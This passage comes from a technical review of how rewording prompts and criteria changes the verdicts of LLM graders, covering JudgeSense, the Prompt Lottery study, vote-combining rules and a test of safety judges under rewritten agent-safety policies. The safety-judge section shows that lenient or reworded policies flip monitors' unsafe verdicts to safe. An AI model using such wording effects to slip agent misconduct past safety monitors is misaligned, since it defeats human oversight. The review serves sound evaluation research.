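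The near-identical rates hinted at the defect, since nine different models are unlikely to share a weakness to the same degree. The defect also reversed part of the ranking. Mistral-7B looked like the most consistent grader before the conversion, at 71.4%, and was the least consistent after it, at 88.2%. It probably gave the same word to both questions more often than the others. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) calls this framing bias, in which a grader can answer "yes" both to a question and to its opposite. Such a grader would have scored perfectly on the uncorrected benchmark. An inverted question tests whether the grader understands the inversion, so it doesn't belong in a set of paraphrases.

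On the relevance and preference tasks, the first version always put the correct answer first, as answer A. Eight of the nine graders chose A on every pair under both wordings, which made them look perfectly consistent and accurate. The results could not show whether they had judged the answers or just picked the first one.

In another superseded version, the researchers used the rebuilt items but only three graders, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the choice of task affects stability more than the choice of grader. They dropped that claim when the larger test showed that the two matter about equally.

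### Hua and colleagues' objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research comes from crude scoring. They tested seven language models as question answerers, not graders, on questions from six benchmarks, each in twelve prompt formats. Older methods score answers by comparing the probabilities of the options or by looking for an exact match, and both can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model phrased it.

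On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy over the twelve prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

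Bad scoring explains only part of the variation, though. When people checked a sample of the answers by hand, they found that on 27% of questions, at least one of the twelve prompts changed whether the model's answer was right.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the objection concerns how to score a model, while JudgeSense tests the scorer. Even if an AI grader makes a benchmark less sensitive to prompt wording, someone still has to measure the grader's own sensitivity. This seems right. Hua and colleagues tried a second grader model on one benchmark and got nearly identical results, but they didn't reword the grader's instructions. Their graders were also given the correct answer, which makes grading much easier than rating coherence.

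Part of the objection does apply here, because JudgeSense counts unreadable replies as changes of verdict. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies in 32.7% of attempts with one half of each pair and 12.2% with the other, so its 15.8-point loss there is weak evidence about its judgment. The 90% rule excludes that result because the grader's repeats agreed only 78.9% of the time.

### Perfect repeats and a wording effect

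In September 2026, Zhu applied test theory, the statistics psychologists use to check exams and questionnaires, to the same problem. In test theory, reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In a pilot with 20 answers, a grader gave each answer the same total on both of its runs, for a perfect reliability of 1.000.

Repeating the same prompt can't show how wording affects scores, so Zhu proposes scoring 210 answers under three wordings and splitting the variance among answers, wordings and everything else. So far the design has been tested only on simulated data, without a real grader. In one simulation, the grader was perfectly consistent under any single wording, but each wording shifted its scores by a different amount. The analysis estimated the wording variance at 0.177 on average, close to the true value of 0.175, while the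 variance between answers was about 1. Reliability for a single wording averaged 0.865, whereas repeating the same prompt would have given 1.000.

Three wordings are enough to reveal such an effect but not to measure it well. Across 200 simulated studies, the estimates of wording variance had a standard deviation of 0.183, which is larger than the variance being estimated. Adding more answers wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only three wordings.

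Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven real graders with smaller changes: typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. They regard a full rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, a stricter view than JudgeSense's. To check consistency, they measure how widely the estimated quality of answers varies within each score, then how much that spread differs between versions of the prompt. They accept a difference of up to 10%. For fluency on SummEval, the difference was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini. No grader met the researchers' standards on every criterion.

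More detailed instructions often helped. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded, the figure dropped from 28% to 10% with a detailed prompt and to 1% when the grader also reasoned step by step. Some other graders improved less or got worse with reasoning, and the measure has no baseline from rerunning the same prompt. Even so, a team with an unstable grader may want to try a clearer prompt before paying to run several.

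### The most that averaging could gain

The losses in JudgeSense put a rough limit on what averaging over paraphrases can achieve. Take a grader with no noise and a question with two possible verdicts, and let m be the share of all wordings under which it gives the right one. Two wordings chosen at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). If m is above one half, a vote over a very large number of wordings is always right, so accuracy on that item rises by 1 − m. Dividing the gain by the loss gives

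(1 − m) / 2m(1 − m) = 1 / 2m

This lies between ½ and 1. In the best case, where most wordings give the right verdict on every unstable item, the gain in accuracy is therefore between half the loss and all of it. The upper end applies to items whose verdicts split almost evenly across wordings, where a vote needs a great many wordings to reach the right verdict reliably. The table also shows a more realistic case, in which 80% of wordings give the right verdict on each unstable item.

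| Task | Upper limit on gain | Unlimited wordings, 80% right | Five wordings, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 5.7 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Preference | 4.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Relevance | 3.4 points | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |

Real gains should be smaller, because voting lowers accuracy on items that the grader gets wrong more often than right. For many uses, gaining at most a point or two of accuracy doesn't justify making five calls.

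Coherence has more room for improvement. If each change moves the score by one point, the average squared difference between two wordings is 0.181. That is twice the variance of the version effect, so τ² is about 0.09, a typical push of 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Averaging five wordings would cut the variance to 0.018. The shared error probably remains much larger. Even the most accurate grader missed the human score on 55% of summaries, and since each miss is at least one point, its mean squared error was at least 0.55. A version effect of 0.09 would be about a sixth of that, or somewhat more if some changes are larger than one point. (Some of those misses may also reflect the human scores, which are rounded averages of three people's ratings.)

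These limits apply to mild rewordings of short instructions. The Prompt Lottery study found larger effects, and graders that apply written safety policies also change more verdicts when someone rewrites the policy than when the same prompt is repeated. The averages also hide large differences between graders. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has far more to gain on coherence than Mistral Medium. A team can measure its own grader's loss with 1,000 calls by running 250 items twice under each of two wordings.

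## Combining verdicts from five paraphrased prompts: the Prompt Lottery study

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave graders five wordings of each prompt and measured how well the verdicts agreed. They also combined the verdicts in several ways and compared the results with human scores. JudgeSense, by contrast, counts the verdicts that change between two wordings but doesn't combine them. The "lottery" is the luck in which wording a team happens to choose.

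### The earlier case for several prompts

The case for using several prompts began with tests of models that answer questions rather than grade answers. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a certain letter. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had a model paraphrase the instructions and checked the results by hand, which left about 200 usable paraphrases per task. On 15 of those 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

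They recommended different measures for different users. A developer who wants to know how robust a model is should average its performance over all the paraphrases. Someone building a product around one fixed prompt should look for the best paraphrase and compare models on that. The two measures can give very different results. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B tied for first place with 74% on its best prompt but averaged 17% across all of them.

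Most of these models were small, and all are now old. On the larger tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues also counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly. Hua and colleagues later blamed this kind of scoring for much of the reported sensitivity.

Their averaging also has a different purpose, which is to estimate more fairly how good a model usually is across many prompts. It doesn't improve any of the model's answers, whereas combining a grader's verdicts on each item can make the verdicts more accurate, because a vote can outweigh an error that only one wording causes.

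### Five wordings and how equivalent they are

Subasic and colleagues tested 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, using 12 datasets. They ran each combination with five graders and five wordings of the prompt, for a total of 825 conditions. The graders were GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B, all at a temperature close to zero. One wording was the original prompt, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is this response clear and easy to comprehend?"

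The Prompt Lottery study checked in several ways that the paraphrased prompts asked for the same thing. People reviewed the paraphrases, and three language models rated the similarity of each pair, giving averages of 79% to 84%. An embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared few words. Three annotators per pair also rated whether the two prompts required the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100.

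These checks go further than JudgeSense's automatic ones. But a rating of 76 suggests that people noticed some differences, and the prompts do contain some large ones:

- To rate an answer's general quality, the original prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. One paraphrase lists accuracy and completeness, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness.
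- To rate how well a reply matches a reference answer, two wordings describe all five score levels, while three describe only the lowest and the highest.
- To rate a summary's factual consistency, one wording shows the grader a reference summary that the other four leave out.

A grader that scores an accurate but confusing answer high for accuracy and low for clarity is following its instructions. By Messing's standard, which requires the task and the inserted text to stay fixed, some of these prompts aren't versions of each other. Others are much closer, such as the five wordings for groundedness, in which the grader is always asked whether the evidence supports the answer.

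### Agreement across wordings

The main measure is Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often verdicts would match if the grader gave each verdict as often as it does now but assigned them to items at random. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

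For a repeat baseline, the researchers ran identical prompts five times on 100 items per grader, which gave a κ of 0.89. Across the five wordings it fell to 0.40 on average. (The paper's text also gives 0.24 and doesn't explain the difference, but its detailed results average 0.40.)

| Task | Verdict | Average κ across wordings | Range over the five graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer grounded in the evidence? | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
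| Is the answer correct? | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Does the reply match the reference? | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes or no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply specific? | Yes or no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes or no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| General quality, MT-Bench prompts | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Dialogue quality | Yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

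Agreement is highest for groundedness, where the wordings are close paraphrases, and low for the MT-Bench prompts, where the criteria change from one wording to the next. But changed criteria can't explain all the disagreement, because the wordings for correctness are also close. Agreement there was only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B.

People were less affected by the wording. Ten freelance annotators scored 650 items under the same sets of wordings, with at least three people per item, and their κ was 0.80. Subasic and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators by about 0.1.

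The size of the gap between people and graders is uncertain because the researchers say they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1 but don't give the formula. Since κ can be negative, they may have converted a scale from −1 to 1. In that case, the human figure would be an ordinary κ of 0.60, which is still well above 0.40.

### Why the effects look larger than JudgeSense's

In JudgeSense, rewording lowered agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points on three tasks and by 18 on the fourth. These drops are much smaller than the fall from 0.89 to 0.40, partly because JudgeSense's main result uses raw agreement, which is usually higher than κ. When Norman and colleagues compared 21 graders with human verdicts on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above κ for every grader, and 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48.

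Agreement is also hard to achieve on a ten-point scale because Fleiss' κ treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. For coherence, Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated a weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median weighted κ across their 25 graders was 0.82, even though the median grader gave exactly the same score under both wordings only 76% of the time.

Using five wordings instead of two can lower some measures of agreement. It doesn't by itself lower Fleiss' κ, which averages over pairs of verdicts. But Subasic and colleagues also report "overlap", the rate of identical verdicts, which was 32% for yes-or-no tasks and 14% for the rest. An average over pairs would be at least 40% for yes-or-no tasks, because at least four of the ten pairs among any five verdicts match. Overlap must therefore require more than two verdicts to be the same, which becomes less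 likely with each added wording. If each wording independently departs from the usual yes-or-no verdict on 10% of items, two wordings agree on 82% of items but all five agree on only 59%.

JudgeSense and the Prompt Lottery study both tested Llama 3.3 70B. On JudgeSense's factuality task, the model gave the same verdict under both wordings 95.2% of the time. Half of the statements in that task are true, so if about half of the model's verdicts are yes, this agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.90. In the Prompt Lottery study, its κ for correctness was 0.38. Neither the choice of model nor the difference between raw agreement and κ can explain a gap that large. The gap probably comes from the Prompt Lottery study's five-point scale, harder items and more varied prompts. JudgeSense rewords a single line, while the Prompt Lottery prompts also change the grader's role, the layout and the descriptions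 of the scores.

The graders are older than the best ones in JudgeSense, and the study has little evidence about newer models. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists. But their figures are for agreement between the two models (0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries), which doesn't show how much either model's verdicts change with the wording.

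### Changes in model rankings

Different verdicts on single items matter less if the systems' ranking stays the same. To check whether it does, the study had one grader score four models' answers under all five wordings, using 100 items per task. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Task | Average τ between wordings | Changes of rank |
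|---|---|---|
| General quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| General quality, persona chats | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. The rankings varied this much even though correctness on SQuAD v2 was one of only two cases in which agreement on single items was above 0.61. The general-quality prompts had some of the lowest agreement, yet on DailyDialog they never changed the ranking.

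The difference may come from how far apart the models are in ability. If four models answer reading questions about equally well, a few changed verdicts can reorder them. A model that is clearly better at conversation will still rank first under a wording that lowers every model's scores by a point. Subasic and colleagues report the ranks without the average scores, so we can't tell how many of the rank changes on SQuAD v2 were between nearly tied models. They conclude that wording affects rankings more on objective tasks, but that conclusion rests on one dataset of reading questions.

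### Comparing the combination rules

Three of the datasets have public human scores: Upheld and Topical-Chat, which contain conversations, and LLM-Arena, which contains chatbot answers. Subasic and colleagues compared four rules for turning five scores into one:

- Take the most common score.
- Take the mean.
- Take the score that more than half of the wordings gave, and drop the item if there isn't one.
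- Do the same, but use the mean where there is no such score.

They call the third rule "plurality" and the first "majority", which is roughly the reverse of normal usage. "Strict majority" is a clearer name for the third. The rules give different results for these three answers:

| Scores under five wordings | Most common | Mean | Strict majority | Strict majority, else mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
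| 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 or 4 | 3.2 | Dropped | 3.2 |

Only the mean separates the top two answers. The next table gives each rule's correlation with human scores, with the original prompt for comparison.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena | Items scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | All |
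| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | All |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | All |
| Strict majority | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | Only those with a majority |
| Strict majority, else mean | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 | All |

The mean is 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 above the original prompt. The figures for the original prompt come from a separate analysis, and the paper doesn't confirm that both used the same items and graders, so these gains are approximate. They are plausible, however. If each wording's scores have a correlation of r with human scores and ρ with one another, and all are equally spread out, the mean of k wordings has a correlation of

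r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The gains in the table require a ρ of about 0.51 on Upheld, 0.66 on Topical-Chat and 0.78 on LLM-Arena, reasonable values for wordings that agree only moderately. With those values, combining unlimited wordings would reach 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56, so using more than five would add at most 0.05.

Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt on two of the three datasets, despite using five times as many calls. This method ignores the minority scores, and the paper doesn't say how it breaks ties such as the one in the bottom row of the example. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) used a different method, calculating the mean from the probabilities a grader assigns to each possible score. It found that the mean consistently beat the most likely score, partly because whole-number scores often tie and miss slight preferences.

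The strict majority has the highest correlations, and Subasic and colleagues recommend it. But it leaves an item unscored when no score wins more than half of the votes, which happened on 41% of items across all the tasks with numerical scores. Those are probably the harder items, on which any method would match people less well, so part of the rule's lead comes from leaving them out. A fair comparison would calculate the mean's correlation on only the items that the strict majority scores.

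Using the mean as a fallback restores the dropped items. The combined rule beats the plain mean on Upheld, 0.61 to 0.54, but loses to it on the other two datasets. Even the Upheld result is uncertain, because the paper reports the same 95% interval, 0.48 to 0.62, for both rules. On this evidence, the plain mean is better for a pipeline that needs a score for every answer, as in training or choosing the best of several answers. A strict majority makes more sense when someone can leave out unclear items or send them to people, as Wang and colleagues did with the questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most.

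Searching for the best wording would have gained much less than averaging. The best of the five beat the original by 0.02 at most, and it wasn't the same one on every dataset. The researchers also looked for features of a prompt that go with higher agreement between graders, such as the role it assigns, its length and its layout. Only a stricter output format seemed to help, and that effect was no longer statistically significant once they held the other features fixed. (They also combined verdicts from different models, which improved reliability less than combining wordings did.)

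### Whether to skip averaging for yes-or-no verdicts

Subasic and colleagues suggest several ways to save calls, including a classifier that predicts which items need more than one. Their simplest advice is to skip averaging for yes-or-no verdicts, because the original prompt matched the consensus of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. Yet κ on these tasks was only 0.26 to 0.39. Both can be true if nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose the original prompt and the consensus judge 100 answers like this:

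| | Consensus: yes | Consensus: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: yes | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Original prompt: no | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 95 answers. But with so many yes verdicts, chance agreement is already 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.9324, so

κ = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) ≈ 0.26

If half of the verdicts were yes and half no, the same 95% agreement would give a κ of about 0.90.

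Statisticians have long known about this effect, and many see it as a defect of κ. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it tends to appear once one verdict makes up more than 60% of the total, and recommends AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the same problem for Fleiss' κ. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports raw agreement and AC1 instead of κ on its deliberately unbalanced test sets. In the example above, AC1 is 0.95.

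Whether AC1 or κ is more useful depends on what the verdicts are for. For estimating the share of good answers, the original prompt gives 96% and the consensus gives 97%, so four extra calls per answer would add little. For catching bad answers, the difference is larger. The original prompt rejects only one of the three answers that the consensus rejects, and the consensus accepts three of the four answers that the original prompt rejects. κ is more useful for this second purpose because it reflects the disagreement over rejected answers, which AC1 hides.

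The 94.7% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the original prompt's verdict is one of the five votes. If all five verdicts were coin tosses, any one would match the majority 69% of the time. And if the grader returned yes at random for 94.7% of answers under each wording, each verdict would match the majority about 94.7% of the time.

Nor can a team assume that its own prompt would do as well as the original. An overlap of 32% means that at least 68 of every 100 items had a dissenting verdict. If the original prompt accounts for about 5 of those, the other four wordings must dissent on an average of at least 16 items each. (The overlap figure may also count disagreements between graders, which would make the wordings look less consistent than they are.)

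The paper contrasts this with numerical scores, where the original prompt matched the consensus in only 44% of cases. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because five yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, while numerical scores produced one on only 59% of items. If the 44% is a share of all items, as seems likely, the original prompt matched the majority score on about 75% of the items that had one, and differed from it on about 15% of all items.

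So the advice is sound when yes and no are both common, or when only the overall pass rate matters. When a rare verdict matters, as in screening for unsafe answers, it is better to check a labelled sample with enough of the rare cases before deciding to use a single prompt.

### The missing comparison with five samples of one prompt

The study compares combining five wordings, which takes five calls, with a single call. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may partly come from judging each item repeatedly. To test this, they would have to average five verdicts sampled from one prompt, so that both methods used five calls.

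The study's baseline suggests that averaging five samples from one prompt could work about as well as averaging five wordings. At a temperature near zero, repeats of one prompt agreed with a κ of 0.89, so averaging them would change little. At a temperature of 0.7, κ fell to 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 across wordings. Five samples would then differ from one another about as much as five wordings do, and by the formula for the mean, averaging helps more when scores differ more. However, a single verdict would probably match people a little less well at the higher temperature, since some of the added variation is noise, so averaging would first have to make up for that loss. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with shuffled score levels, repeats at a temperature of 0.3 produced about two thirds of the improvement that new orders did.

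Repeated sampling is also simpler to set up. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* averages eight scores for an answer, all requested in a single call. Nobody has to write paraphrases or check that they are equivalent.

Some evidence suggests that repeats can't entirely replace new wordings. Yagubyan ran two wordings 20 times each on ten questions. The majority winner differed between the wordings on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, so even 20 repeats didn't always remove the effect of the wording. But the test was very small, and when a grader is almost evenly split on a question, the majority could also change by chance. One of the two prompts also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

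*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares different prompts with repeats of a single prompt, a comparison the Prompt Lottery study lacks. Two graders, Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B, checked proofs with 12 different prompts and with 12 runs of the best single prompt. The different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts, even though the researchers favoured the repeated prompt by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all 12 prompts into one long prompt did about as well as a basic prompt. Each of the 12 prompts targets a different kind of flaw, so together they cover more of a proof than any one of them does. Paraphrases of a single instruction don't have that advantage, so their benefit over repeats may be smaller.

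## Rewriting the criterion itself: a test on agent-safety policies

Rewording an instruction usually leaves the right verdict unchanged, but rewording a criterion is riskier because the criterion defines the right verdict. If its meaning shifts a little and the grader changes its verdict, the grader may be following the new wording. Someone has to establish that the rewritten criteria mean the same thing before averaging verdicts over them.

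In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had people do this. Their graders read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then return "safe" or "unsafe". The policy lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorization.

### Certifying that two policies are equivalent

A language model rewrote the policy in five ways for each case. The paper illustrates them with a single clause:

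| Change | Clause |
|---|---|
| Original | "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." |
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." |
| Exception moved to the front | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." A second sentence makes any other sharing a violation. |
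| Weaker force | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." |
| Safe conduct first | The clause describes proper handling of private information, then calls unverified sharing a sign of unsafe behavior. |

The first three changes are meant to keep the meaning and the last two to shift it slightly. Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions:

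- Force: whether a "must" is still a "must".
- Scope: whether the policy covers the same conduct.
- Exceptions: whether the same ones apply under the same conditions.
- Burden of proof: who has to justify the conduct.
- Default: which verdict applies when the evidence is unclear.
- Threshold: how serious the conduct must be to count as unsafe.

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved all six dimensions. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time, and the model redid the rest until they passed. Only 30% of the other two kinds of rewrite preserved all six dimensions.

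This is a much stricter test than the checks in JudgeSense or the Prompt Lottery study, but the paper's own examples suggest that it can still let through changes in meaning. Authorization differs from consent, since a court order can authorize a disclosure that the person concerned never agreed to. Moving the exception also changes the policy from requiring authorization for sharing to allowing any authorized sharing, even if another part of the policy would forbid it. Some of the flips below may therefore be reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

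### Flips under equivalent and looser policies

The cases came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 of them and the other graders 200 to 245, all at temperature zero. The four middle columns, from syntax to the pooled figure, show excess flips, which are the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite minus the repeat baseline. The right-hand column shows a raw rate from a separate test with a deliberately looser policy.

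| Grader | Repeat baseline | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three pooled | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

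Pooled excess flips were between 1.1% and 3.6% for three of the four small graders, and GPT-5.4-mini's 1.1% could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash did worse and often gave unreadable replies. Counting all of those as flips would raise its pooled figure to 26.6%. For the other three graders, moving the exceptions caused the most flips. In one case that humans had labeled safe, an agent republished an article from a public health website. DeepSeek rated it safe in all three runs of the original policy, but unsafe when synonyms replaced some words or the exceptions came first, on the grounds that the agent had not verified authorization.

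GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no excess flips. Peng and colleagues also found weaker models more sensitive to changes in the prompt. But one large model is little evidence about large models in general, and the method may subtract too much noise. The repeat baseline is how often two single runs disagree, while Weng and colleagues appear to compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of three runs, which is steadier than a single run. Two single runs disagree about twice as often as one run departs from the majority, as with Shi and colleagues' stability figures, so the baseline would be up to twice the noise in the comparison. The paper's odds ratios fit this reading, since they imply noise rates of about half the stated baselines. In the extreme case, about 3 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% raw flip rate would be noise and 2 points would be the effect of wording.

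The looser policy covers the same six kinds of conduct but replaces "must not" with "should avoid" and "any" with "clearly and significantly". It also changes the default for doubtful cases from unsafe to safe. The graders' verdicts do depend on the policy. Switching from strict to loose changed 32–71% of the small graders' verdicts, and across all five graders, all but one of the flips went from unsafe to safe.

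The looser policy changed more verdicts than the equivalent rewrites did, from about five times as many with Gemini 3 Flash to more than fifty times as many with GPT-5.4-mini. For the whole policy, these figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The conclusion holds up better for single phrases, since weakening only the force of the policy produced excess flips of −2.5% to 6.1%, much like the equivalent rewrites. Much of the looser policy's effect may therefore come from its new default and threshold rather than from "should avoid" alone.

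The rates don't carry over well to other policies or later runs. Under a second policy, written around ASSEBench's categories, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest pooled excess flips among the small graders to the most (6.1%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 0.5%. When the researchers later repeated the original test, Gemini 3 Flash's pooled figure was 3.2% instead of 7.6%, possibly because the provider had updated the model. A team would have to test its own policy and retest it after model updates.

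### Flips on clear cases

ASSEBench has two human labels for each case, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels agree, and they call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case with an equivalent policy. Between 18% and 43% of the small graders' flips under the five rewrites were unreasonable, compared with 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

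These shares are hard to interpret because they depend on the design of the test. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and between half and three quarters of the ASSEBench cases were clear, depending on the grader, so random flips would put roughly 30–45% in this category. The shares also include noise, which is probably why GPT-5.6 Sol has a substantial share despite showing no excess flips. The paper's overall score for graders has the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54 and GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, and GPT-5.6 Sol's entire deduction comes from this share.

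Excess flips are better evidence. Their rate was 2.7% on clear cases and 3.8% on ambiguous cases for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek. So a team can't assume that wording matters only in close calls.

The looser policy also changed many verdicts on clear cases, where the human label was the same under both of ASSEBench's standards. The share changed ranged from 30% for Gemini 3 Flash to 68% for DeepSeek. Those standards aren't worded like the two policies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the graders overreact to lenient language. The test only checks whether verdicts move in the right direction, so a grader that moves too far still passes.

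### Equivalent wordings that are harder to follow

Criteria with the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to apply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for a helper's behavior in a support conversation, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice. Each criterion has an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning. A narrower requirement appears in two more forms, one with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and one with an exception. All four forms are available in Korean and English.

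Six inexpensive graders changed their verdict between forms with the same meaning in 11–15% of cases. These figures include noise, and Claude drafted all the material without any person checking that the forms were equivalent. On short constructed cases with Korean criteria, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano, which was also the least consistent when given the same prompt again. Claude Opus 5.5 never exceeded 3.5% on either pair of forms, but it was the only grader whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, and 9.5% of its verdicts were missing.

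Some of these flips had an obvious cause. One negated criterion required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stated in its output that the counselor had summarized, but it applied the Korean version of the criterion backwards and marked it as violated. Across the six graders, 25 verdicts on this criterion changed between the two Korean forms but not between the two English ones. In 23 of these cases, the verdict on the Korean negated form differed from the other three.

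Averaging works poorly when some versions are much worse than others. Suppose a grader errs on 5% of items with an affirmative criterion and on 20% with each of two negated ones. If the errors are independent, a majority of the three is wrong with probability

2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.056

The vote takes three calls and is slightly less accurate than the affirmative criterion alone. Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible, which needs no extra calls.

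### Averaging over rewritten criteria

Weng and colleagues didn't test whether averaging over equivalent policies helps, leaving that for future work. They did derive a limit on how often a majority vote among three different graders flips. If the graders flip independently, with an average probability of u, the majority flips with a probability of at most 3u². They set u to 0.35 and get a limit of 0.37, which is too high to be useful. But u should be the probability that a verdict flips, and 0.35 is close to the share of flips that fall on clear cases. With a flip probability of 7%, the limit would be about 1.5%.

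Nobody seems to have published a direct test of averaging verdicts over certified paraphrases of a criterion. The Prompt Lottery study averaged over reworded prompts, but some of its wordings changed the criteria. In the closest test that kept the meaning fixed, Kim and colleagues reversed the score scale, and mixing the two directions did not clearly beat repeating a single one. They point out that opposite versions cancel a bias only if they push the score equally far in opposite directions, which having the same meaning doesn't guarantee. Their results also suggest that scores for coherence and relevance are more fragile than scores for a summary's consistency with its source. Reversing the scale changed consistency scores less for six of the seven graders, perhaps because consistency can be checked against a text.

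In principle, averaging over truly equivalent versions should shrink the version effect, just as it shrinks the effect of any other change in wording. By the same argument as for JudgeSense, the excess flips limit the gain in accuracy to roughly 3.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Mixing "must not" with "should avoid" does something else, because it blends two standards. Suppose a grader calls a case unsafe with probability s under strict wordings and l under loose ones, and that a fraction f of the wordings are loose. With enough wordings, the average settles at

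(1 − f) × s + f × l

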